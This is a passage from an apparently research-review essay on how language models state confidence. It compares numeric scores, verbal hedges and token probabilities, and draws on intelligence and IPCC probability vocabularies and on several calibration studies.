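Agreement among samples falls from first place to last when the score excludes accuracy gains that no threshold can deliver. Four samples produce very few confidence values, so many answers tie for the highest. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy, where the user has rejected every answer. A straight line from the tied group to that endpoint shows accuracy rising, but no threshold can separate the tied answers, and rejecting some of them at random wouldn't raise accuracy. Token probabilities have almost no ties, so their score doesn't change.

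The same study also tested a scale of 0 to 9 in place of 0 to 100. The clustering was more obvious on the shorter scale, where Qwen3-32B used only seven of the ten values, mostly 8 and 9. The shorter scale still did as well as the longer one. Qwen3-32B's area under the step curve was 0.716 on the shorter scale and 0.713 on the longer one, and the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 0.773 and 0.771.

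### Recovering detail from the digits

A model that writes "95" may have come close to writing "85". Merdjanovska and colleagues use these near misses to break ties. They replace the written number with an average over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8, 8 with probability 0.15 and 7 with probability 0.05, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The tens digit contributes 87.5 and the units digit 4.5, so the formula gives a confidence of 92, although the model wrote 95. This is an approximation because the formula treats the two digits as independent, while the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit already written.

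On the film reviews, the weighting turned eight confidence values into 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, the area under the step curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the weighting gave users more thresholds to choose from but hardly improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. It requires no extra output from the model, but it needs access to token probabilities. Users without that access can average several stated confidences instead. Averaging four samples achieved almost the same area but took about four times as much computation.

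Some of the extra detail in numeric ratings is noise. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model rated its confidence in the same answers twice, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.63. With that much variation, a difference between 91 and 92 on a single run means little.

### When almost every answer gets 95 or more

Clustering is most extreme in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions, with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. On average, 91.7% of the confidence reports were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a confidence below 50. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Nearly all of that separation came from the few reports below the ceiling.

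For most of these answers, a shorter numeric scale would only turn the 95s and 100s into 5s. Cacioli predicted that ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", would fix the reported confidence of at least two models, but they fixed none. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell to between 0.2% and 4.2% in five models, and most replies from the other two were unusable.

The prompt probably caused this collapse. It told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above", although they had not answered yet. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses the same ten categories in a separate step, where the model sees the question and its earlier answer. Cacioli also cautions that the result concerns one particular prompt. The result is a reason to ask a small model for its answer before asking for a label, but it is weak evidence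 about whether words work better or worse than numbers.

Averaged across the seven models, confidence was higher on the questions that more of them got right, with a correlation of 0.50. But a user learns very little from one model's report of 95 on one question. Relabelling the scale can't change that. Improvement requires a different prompt, token probabilities, or training that widens the range of values a model uses.

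### When five labels lose information

Converting values to labels can lose only the differences between values that share a label. The table shows three invented models, each of which uses three values equally often. The last column converts their reports to five labels that cover equal ranges.

| Values the model writes | Share of answers right at each value | AUROC with numbers | AUROC with five labels |
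|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70, 90 | 75%, 85%, 95% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90, 95, 100 | 75%, 85%, 95% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90, 95, 100 | 85%, 85%, 85% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a model writes only 50, 70 and 90, switching to five labels loses no information, because each value gets its own label. The coarser scale only makes the clustering visible. If a model's answers are 85% right whatever number it gives, the switch also loses nothing, because the numbers didn't show which answers were more likely to be right. Five labels do lose information when a model's accuracy differs between 90, 95 and 100, because all three fall under "very likely".

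Real models often resemble the middle row, because the values they report most often are near the top of the scale. On the film reviews, Qwen3-32B's 527 most confident answers were wrong 1.3% of the time. The next 140 all had the same confidence value and were wrong about 5% of the time. That value was most likely 90%, since more than half of all the reports were exactly 95%. A top label covering 80 to 100% would merge the two groups and hide a fourfold difference in the error rate.

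Before choosing labels, anyone with a few hundred past answers can compare accuracy at the values each label would merge. If accuracy differs, the scale needs narrower labels at the top. Without past answers, it is safer to ask for a number from 0 to 20 and group the values later, since a program can merge 18, 19 and 20 into "very likely" but can't recover the original number from the label.

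## What confidence words mean to people and to models

When a program merges 18, 19 and 20 into "very likely", its designer knows what the label covers, but readers who see only the words have to guess, and they guess differently. Intelligence agencies had this problem long before language models existed.

### Kent's chart and the official scales

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official who had read the estimate was startled to hear this, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance, although they had all agreed to the sentence.

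Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes an attempt to give phrases about likelihood agreed meanings. Kent and a colleague first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support or the words could convey. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands between impossibility and certainty. They assigned no odds to "possible" and wanted writers never to modify it. Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

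Official scales came later. One is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that binds US intelligence agencies. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research. The table compares the percentages in these two scales with those in Kent's chart and a scale from UK Defence Intelligence.

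| Label | Kent | US intelligence | IPCC | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99 | 95–99 | 99–100 | over 90 |
| Very likely | – | 80–95 | 90–100 | 75–85 |
| Likely or probable | 63–87 | 55–80 | 66–100 | 55–70 |
| About even | 40–60 | 45–55 | 33–66 | – |
| Unlikely | 20–40 | 20–45 | 0–33 | 15–20 |
| Very unlikely | – | 5–20 | 0–10 | under 10 |
| Almost no chance | 2–12 | 1–5 | 0–1 | – |

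The US and UK meanings of "unlikely" barely overlap, even though the two countries share intelligence. The IPCC's bands do overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and the IPCC deliberately keeps their boundaries fuzzy.

Both the IPCC and the US directive distinguish "confidence" from likelihood. The US directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC's five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", describe the evidence and the agreement among experts, and its guidance warns against reading them as probabilities. An IPCC author could therefore take a model's "high confidence" as a comment on the evidence, which is closer to the resilience of a credence than to its size.

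### How people read the words

Alongside Kent's essay, the journal published Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. Of 41 expressions, 16 met this standard, including "probably" (90% of analysts within 10 points of 75%) and "likely" (83% within 10 points of 70%). "Possibly" and "serious possibility" did not, with only about half of the analysts near the most common answer. Policy officers, who read the analysts' reports, tended to give lower numbers than the analysts did. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers.

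Wark's test for consensus was lenient, since someone who read "probably" as 65% and someone who read it as 85% both counted as agreeing. Still, respondents agreed much more on some words than on others, and the phrase behind the Yugoslav misunderstanding was among those they agreed on least.

People often interpret confidence words differently from their official definitions, even when they can look those definitions up. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, analyzed how members of the public read eight sentences from an IPCC report. The sentences used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", and readers could consult the IPCC's table of meanings. Only 27% of the British readers' best estimates and 25% of the Australians' fell within the IPCC's official ranges. The IPCC's "very likely"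 starts at 90%, which is higher than what most people mean by the phrase.

Ho and colleagues then built new bands from how American readers understood the words. The better of their two methods put "very likely" at 75 to 100% and "likely" at 40 to 75%. These bands captured 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones, which is a clear improvement, but about half the estimates still fell outside bands designed to fit ordinary usage. The bands also depend on which other words are in the set. "Likely" starts at 40% here only because four words had to cover the whole scale and none of them meant "about even".

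*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covers 25 samples of readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Lay readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings moved towards the official meanings when the sentence gave the numeric range next to the word, where it is harder to miss than in a separate table. Interpretations also differ by language. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did, and varied more among themselves.

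People who read a confidence word differently have no reason to object to it until someone asks them for a number, so a lack of objections doesn't show that they agree on its meaning. Kent's board, for example, hadn't objected to "serious possibility". Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, who relied on a lack of objections when he expected no change to the IPCC's terms, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to them.

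### What an average hides

Researchers often summarize such surveys by giving each word one number. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled several studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. The next table compares some of their values with those of two groups of intelligence analysts from Ho and colleagues' study. Each analyst rated how well different probabilities fitted each word. The figures are the average best-fitting probability, with the standard deviation in brackets.

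| Expression | Pooled studies | UK analysts | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 0.92 | 0.89 (0.15) | 0.84 (0.24) |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.83 (0.11) | 0.83 (0.17) |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.74 (0.20) | 0.69 (0.25) |
| Even chance | – | 0.50 (0.18) | 0.48 (0.24) |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.28 (0.28) | 0.31 (0.29) |

The averages for "very likely" agree closely, but the analysts' individual readings vary a great deal, so the close averages don't show that the phrase is well defined. The pooled table doesn't report the spread. Some of the variation must be noise in the method, because readings of "even chance" have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and few analysts can really be unsure what that phrase means.

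Readings of "likely" vary more than the pooled table shows. In one of the studies behind it, the middle half of readings ran from 0.55 to 0.85. Duan and colleagues entered only the midpoint, 0.70, and averaged it with values from other studies to get the final figure of 0.655.

That disagreement worsens the expected Brier score more than rounding does. Both add the square of the error to the score. Suppose a model's "likely" claims come true exactly 70% of the time, and everyone in the middle half of readers takes "likely" to mean exactly 0.70. The other half are off by at least 0.15, so the average reader's score still rises by at least ½ × 0.15², or about 0.011. That is more than three times the average increase from rounding to five equal labels.

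The average meaning people give a confidence word can be one that few of them hold. Surveys of how people interpret "possible" find two clusters of readers, one near zero and one near 50%. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz's widely used synthesis of 20 studies puts the average at about 37%, which describes neither group well.

Pooling can also rank phrases in an odd order. In Duan and colleagues' table, "absolutely certain" has a lower value (0.92) than "certain" (0.962), presumably because different people rated the two phrases in different studies.

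Stacked hedges are also hard to interpret. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean about 75%, multiplying them for "we believe it likely" would give 56%. Kent thought this ridiculous and ruled that only "likely" should count. Duan and colleagues cite research in which listeners tend to average such terms instead. A model's "I think it's likely" could therefore mean different things depending on which of these three rules the reader applies.

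### How models read the words

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared language models with 123 people on 17 expressions. They put each expression into short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked how probable the event was. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely", but the medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" also shifted by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts.

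Tang and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, from numbers to words. They gave GPT-4 twenty measurements, such as heights, and asked it to choose a label for the chance that the next one would fall in a certain range. Its choices were better than random, but it often kept the same label when a change to the question should have raised the probability. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

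Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) ran a much broader test in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, using eleven expressions and 19 models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They showed each expression on its own, asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and repeated every question ten times. They used Mosteller and Youtz's averages as the human benchmark.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to read the other words as more probable than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. For other words, you can work out the size of the gap from pairs of opposites. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact mirror images, their values would add up to 100.

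| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average gap per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

These gaps are small compared with the disagreement among people. The study's abstract reports a particular upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that is weak. The bias was only 2.1 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, a borderline significant difference, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

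The direction of the gap could still matter when the stakes are high. If a model uses "unlikely" for slightly higher probabilities than a patient would, "side effects are unlikely" will reassure the patient more than it should. The benchmark is old, however, so part of the gap may reflect changes in how people use these words.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model used words consistently. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models averaged more than 25 points, the difference a model would get by always answering 50. The best models thus have their own fairly stable meanings for these words, but a small model's "likely" may not stand for any particular probability.

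Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent from run to run but made them disagree more with one another. It also caused some strange failures. In one run, GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was judging how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

Duan and colleagues report far larger gaps between models and people, but they measured something else. They collected answers in which models hedged in words, then fitted a number to each phrase to best predict which answers were correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted values were 0.677 for "almost certain", 0.355 for "very likely" and 0 for "likely", compared with human values of 0.92, 0.853 and 0.655.

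A value fitted to correct answers measures how often GPT-4o is right when it uses a word, not how it understands the word, so it doesn't support their claim that GPT-4o means something different by these words. An overconfident speaker can understand "very likely" and still be wrong most of the time when using it.

The fitted numbers are also hard to interpret as probabilities. Every GPT-4o value in the published table is a multiple of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31 and 0.677 is 21/31), and the values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Freely fitted probabilities would be unlikely to follow this pattern, so the values may be ranks or rescaled numbers. If so, the zero for "likely" would only mean that it came last. The study by Petridis and colleagues is better evidence of how models interpret confidence words.

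### When a model has its own opinion

A model also has to interpret other people's hedges, for instance when it summarizes an expert's report. Belem and colleagues tested this in 2024 by pairing confidence words with statements that a model judged true or false. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, models assigned the same word a higher probability when they judged the statement true. People showed a much smaller bias in the same direction.

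Suppose a geographer says it is "likely" that Canberra is the capital of Australia and "likely" that Lake Superior is the deepest lake in the world. A reader should give the same number for both claims when estimating the geographer's confidence, but different numbers, based on what the reader knows, when estimating how probable the claims are. A model's bias toward its own confidence is an error only when the question is about the geographer's confidence.

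Neither 2026 study confirms or refutes the finding, because Petridis and colleagues deliberately showed the words without any statement, and Duan and colleagues studied the words models use about their own answers. The 2024 evaluation can't settle it either, because it asked models for their own estimate of each event's probability, so differences in those estimates could legitimately affect the answers. Until someone repeats the test on current models, it is safer to pass on an expert's confidence in the expert's exact words or number than to let a model translate it.

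### A misunderstanding that nobody notices

Suppose a model always writes "likely" for claims it gives a probability of 0.7, and 70% of those claims turn out to be true. Suppose also that a reader always takes "likely" to mean 0.85. Both use the word consistently, and both uses are ordinary, since 0.7 and 0.85 fall within Kent's band and the IPCC's.

If a reader gains $1 for acting on a true claim and loses $4 for acting on a false one, acting is profitable only when the probability that the claim is true exceeds 0.8. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 85% expects 85 of 100 "likely" claims to be true, for a gain of $25. But if the model uses "likely" for 70% and is perfectly calibrated, only 70 are true, so the reader loses $50 and should not have acted on any of them.

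The error grows when claims are combined. If a model uses a label for claims with probability 0.7 and the reader takes it to mean 0.85, the probability that three independent claims with that label are all true is 0.34 by the model's figure and 0.61 by the reader's. The reader would therefore think the three claims are probably all true when the model's figure implies that they probably aren't, though the two agree on every label.

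To discover the problem, the reader has to keep a record of outcomes or ask for a number, as the State Department official did. Discussing it further in words wouldn't reveal it, because the two would still agree that "very likely" is stronger than "likely" and "likely" is stronger than "even chance". AUROC wouldn't reveal it either, since it depends only on that order.

### Printing a range beside each label

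The obvious remedy is to write "likely (55–80%)", using the US intelligence band, instead of "likely". The reader in the example can then no longer take the word to mean 0.85, which is above the band. A reader who takes the midpoint gets 0.675, which is close to the model's 0.7 and low enough to stop the bad bets.

How well this remedy works depends on the band, though. The IPCC's version, "likely (66–100%)", includes both 0.7 and 0.85. Its midpoint is 0.83, so a reader who took the midpoint would make almost the same mistake as before. Bands that overlap or run all the way to certainty are poor choices to print beside a label, because they tell the reader much less than bands that divide the scale without overlap.

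Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC let report authors narrow a term's default range when their data justified it. "Likely" might cover 60 to 85% by default, but they could write "likely (65–75%)". The IPCC already goes further in its own guidance, where it prefers a probability range or a full distribution, without the verbal terms, whenever there is enough information.

A range such as "55–80%" is still ambiguous. It could mean that the model has one probability that falls within the range, or that it can't narrow its estimate any further. Ho and colleagues point out that a single number is ambiguous too, since readers may take "70%" as exact, approximate or a minimum. Printing a range shows readers which probabilities "likely" covers, but the model must also be calibrated for its "likely" claims to come true 55 to 80% of the time.

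Once a label includes a numeric range, the word itself adds little. A reader choosing a bet or combining claims could use "category C (55–80%)" just as well as "likely (55–80%)". The format is then a numeric scale with a few permitted values, and it has the drawbacks of one. If probabilities are spread evenly between 55 and 80% and the reader takes the midpoint, rounding adds 0.005 to the Brier score, compared with the 0.0225 added by the misunderstanding in the example.

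Including a word with the number still has some value. Most people prefer to communicate uncertainty in words, and Ho and colleagues recommend combining the two formats partly because readers differ in which one they find easier. But Kent noticed that calling a 30% chance of something important "unlikely" makes it sound as if the reader can forget about it, even though a chance that large is highly significant. For a serious risk, "30%" or "20–40%" alone is clearer than the same figure with a reassuring word.

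## Tests of words against numbers in language models

A model could attach the word "likely" to the wrong answers even if all readers agreed on what it means. Several studies have asked models to state their confidence in words and in numbers, then checked how well each matched the accuracy of their answers. In the best-known early test, numbers did about as well as words or better, but words have mostly done better in the larger studies since 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers turn words into probabilities and phrase the request.

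### Choosing from a list of expressions

Tian and colleagues tested five models that are long out of date: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Each model answered 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The models gave their confidence either as a probability or as an expression from a fixed list.

The table gives the average ECE over the five models. "Survey values" are the probabilities people take the expressions to mean, and "fitted values" are how often answers given with each expression were correct on separate questions.

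| Format | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, one guess | 0.057 | 0.220 | 0.382 |
| Number, four guesses | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.256 |
| Words, survey values | 0.086 | 0.175 | 0.349 |
| Words, fitted values | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.098 |
| Number, two guesses, rescaled with data | 0.052 | 0.042 | 0.087 |

With the survey values, words had a lower ECE than a single number in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped more than switching to words.

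Comparing words with fitted values to raw numbers is unfair, because only the words have been corrected with data. Words do far better in that comparison, but their advantage disappears when the numbers are corrected too, using a single adjustable parameter (last row).

On the misconception questions, Llama-2's words had an ECE of 0.376 with the survey values and 0.047 with the fitted ones. The model's output was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the conversion table. The fitted values barely changed how well the words separated right answers from wrong ones, which Tian and colleagues measured by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. Averaged over all 15 combinations, that area was 0.69 with the survey values and 0.68 with the fitted ones, compared with 0.71 for a single number. The area also depends on how many answers were right,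 which can vary with the prompt, so the small lead for numbers is weak evidence that they separate answers better.

### Letting models hedge in their own words

People rarely choose their hedges from a list, so Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, let models hedge in their own words. Scoring such hedges requires a mapper, a program that estimates how confident a sentence would sound to people.

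To build a mapper that converts wording into a confidence score, researchers had four commercial models write sentences at five levels of confidence, then paid people to rate the confidence of 10,000 of them from 0 to 100. The mapper, a small language model, had a root-mean-square error of about 7 points on the test sentences. GPT-5 had an error of about 14 points when asked for the same ratings, and it took 11 minutes to do what the mapper did in about a second.

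The 7-point figure probably makes the mapper look better than it is. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings that were far from the average for a sentence's intended level, then kept only sentences with at least three ratings left. That reduced 10,000 sentences to 1,622, of which only 64 expressed high confidence. Since people disagree widely about hedges, a test set limited to sentences they agree on is easier for the mapper.

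The next test compared hedges with stated numbers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. The results are averages over ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

| What the prompt asked for | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| An answer, with hedging if unsure | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| An answer and a number | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Without an instruction to hedge, the models' wording gave almost no indication of which answers were right. With the instruction, hedges had a lower ECE than numbers in seven of the ten models, but AUROC was higher for hedges in five models and for numbers in the other five. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had an AUROC of 0.82 with hedges and 0.49 with numbers, while GPT-5 had 0.53 with hedges and 0.72 with numbers.

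Three of the models also answered questions from two other factual datasets. Hedges had the lower ECE in all six model-dataset pairs, and numbers had the higher AUROC in five. So the hedges were better calibrated but not better at separating right answers from wrong ones. We would expect this if hedges simply translate into lower numbers than the ones models write, since lower confidence reduces ECE wherever models are overconfident.

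Refusals make the AUROC figures harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when computing AUROC but left refusals out of ECE. An instruction to hedge may also make a model refuse more often, and a refusal gives only a yes-or-no signal of confidence.

### Eighty models and one judge

The broadest comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), covers 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. A single prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer, a numeric confidence score and wording that conveyed any doubt. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, then scored the hedges in each response. The study compared these hedge scores with the stated numbers and with the average token probability of the response. On average, the hedge scores beat the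 next-best method by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC.

Asking for numbers and words in the same prompt means that all the scores describe the same answer. But a model that has just written a number may produce words that match it, so the result may not hold for a words-only prompt.

The judge's scoring is a bigger problem. Small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no doubt, and the judge tended to score such responses as highly uncertain. Because many of these responses were also wrong, this raised the AUROC of the small models' hedges even when the models had expressed no doubt, according to the paper.

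A capable judge may also notice that an answer is wrong and read its hedges as less confident, the bias that Belem and colleagues reported. If Llama 4 Maverick did this, the hedge scores would partly reflect the judge's knowledge but be credited to the smaller models. The paper checked the judge only in a small experiment, so the 10% advantage it reports for words is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of models tested.

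### Seven languages

Terranova and colleagues did not use a judge of this kind. They tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. One prompt asked for an answer with a percentage, and another asked for an answer with a hedge in the model's own words. Percentages were the worst calibrated of the methods. Hedges were better, but token probabilities and agreement among ten sampled answers were both better than hedges.

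Their mapper compares a new hedge with 560 hedges that native speakers rated, and averages the ratings of the most similar ones. Its estimates were off by 0.075 on average, half the error of a trained network like the one Tao and colleagues used for their hedging dataset. A few hundred examples are probably too few to train such a network well.

The mapper gives each hedge a distribution over probabilities instead of a single value, which is closer to how people read hedges. As a result, the study scored the two formats differently. When ECE is computed, a stated 80% falls into one bin, while a hedge centred on 80% is spread over several. If answers with that hedge are right 80% of the time, the hedge has no error as a single value but some error once spread out. Errors from different hedges can also cancel within a bin, so it is unclear which format the difference in scoring favours.

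The ranking of the methods also depends on the kind of question. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, so its token probability directly measures the model's preference among the options. When Terranova and colleagues repeated part of the test on five models without showing the options, the hedges had a slightly lower ECE than token probabilities (0.49 against 0.54). They didn't test stated numbers in this setting.

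Neither signal was useful there. The models got only about a quarter of the questions right, and the hedges had a Brier score of 0.405. Assigning every answer a probability of 0.25 would have scored better, at 0.19.

Results for hedges also vary by language. Terranova and colleagues compared every pair of languages on four measures, including accuracy, and found significant differences in 42 of 84 comparisons for hedges and 10 of 84 for percentages. The results for percentages varied more from model to model, which makes real differences between languages harder to detect, so this is only weak evidence that percentages are more consistent across languages.

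### How much the prompt matters

None of the three later studies tested a fixed set of labels. A model that chooses from a list has to grade every answer, while a model that hedges freely can state an answer with no hedge, and the mapper then has to judge how confident it sounds. The success of free hedging therefore doesn't show that five labels would work as well.

Whether words or numbers are better calibrated can also depend on the prompt used to elicit the numbers. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's stated numbers had an ECE of 0.065 when Tian and colleagues asked for four guesses with their probabilities, but 0.340 when they asked for one guess and then for its probability in a second round. The model's words, converted to probabilities using the survey values, had an ECE of 0.166.

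Small changes in wording matter much less. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the rewording didn't change the meaning of a model's answer, the model's stated confidence typically varied by only 0.01 or 0.02. Tian and colleagues found large effects when they changed what the model had to do before it stated its confidence, by asking for alternatives or splitting the conversation in two.

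Other differences between studies affect both formats. In the 80-model study, the AUROC of hedges was over 10% higher on subjects that require reasoning, such as mathematics, than on subjects that rely on knowledge, such as law. GPT-5's hedges also became substantially more reliable on SimpleQA when it used about 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning per question before answering. A study that uses reasoning for only one format would confuse the effect of reasoning with the effect of format.

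The rule for marking answers can also affect the comparison. Kim and Kang, who compared stated numbers with token probabilities, normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match changed the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.181 when they measured token probabilities after a bare question, but by only 0.005 when they used the prompt that had produced the answer. Changing the numeric scale mattered less, and the prompt still strongly affected the comparison when models gave confidence from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1.

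### Confidence in the question or in the answer

Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question to test whether a model's stated confidence changed when its answer did. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in one sample and Sydney in another, at least one answer is wrong, so its confidence in the two should usually differ. On two of the datasets, stated confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, but only by 0.03 and 0.07. Asking the model whether an answer was true, and taking the probability of the token "True" as its confidence, gave gaps of 0.18 and 0.25.

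Models' confidence may therefore depend more on the question than on the answer. Confidence based only on the question can still score well. Xia and colleagues simulated a method that was given each question's difficulty but not the answer, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a method can help a user decide which questions to check, but not choose between two answers to the same question.

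Kim and Kang tested this more directly by supplying the answers themselves. Their five models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer generated by another model. The wrong answer got more confidence in 22% of pairs, and the two got equal confidence in 46%. On trivia questions, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of as an accepted alias raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the effect of being correct.

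Both studies used numeric confidence. I see no reason to expect words to solve this problem, because a model that rates the question can do so as easily with "likely" as with 0.7.

### Ten labels, a hundred-point scale and token probabilities

The comparison that comes closest to testing a graded scale is in Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro without extended reasoning. In a separate step, each model rated its confidence in its answer, either on a scale of ten labels or from 0 to 100. Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen option.

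Later, the model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this decision when it stated its confidence. The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, and how much better it predicted the later decision.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness | Median difference |
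|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

The ranges cover the eight combinations of model and dataset. Labels and numbers were about equally poor at identifying correct answers, but both were usually much better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. Token probabilities predicted the two outcomes about equally well. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a capable model's stated probability predicts its decisions. Consistency between a model's statements and its decisions is therefore not evidence that the statements are accurate.

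A difference in AUROC alone doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model makes poor estimates of its chance of being right and withholds every answer it rates below 60%. Those estimates will perfectly predict which answers it withholds but poorly predict which are correct, even though they are estimates of correctness.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decision, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was correct. Kumaran interprets the remainder as a readiness to commit to the answer, but it could also be an error in the model's internal estimate that affects both its stated confidence and its decision.

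Measurements inside the two Gemma models favour Kumaran's interpretation. The models' internal activity just after answering predicted the later decision, and the pattern linked to the decision was almost unrelated to the pattern linked to correctness. In Gemma 4, artificially strengthening or weakening a pattern tied to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers. But under either interpretation, stated confidence adds almost no information about whether the answer is right beyond what token probabilities already contain.

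Stated confidence also predicted decisions better than correctness in four reasoning models, including on difficult questions with free-form answers. The advantage of token probabilities is less general, because Kumaran measured it on multiple-choice questions, the setting that suits them best.

### What a new format can repair

Labels did have one clear advantage in Kumaran's study. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers, which made its numbers useless. When it chose from ten labels instead, its ratings varied enough to predict its later decisions. Changing the format can therefore stop a model from giving nearly every answer the highest rating, although Gemma 4's labels were still poor at identifying right answers.

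A change of format can also lower a model's average confidence, as hedging did on SimpleQA. But anyone with a few hundred marked answers can lower numeric probabilities by rescaling them, as the last row of Tian and colleagues' results shows. Lower confidence is most valuable when no marked answers are available, and in that case it depends on the mapper or survey that assigns values to the words.

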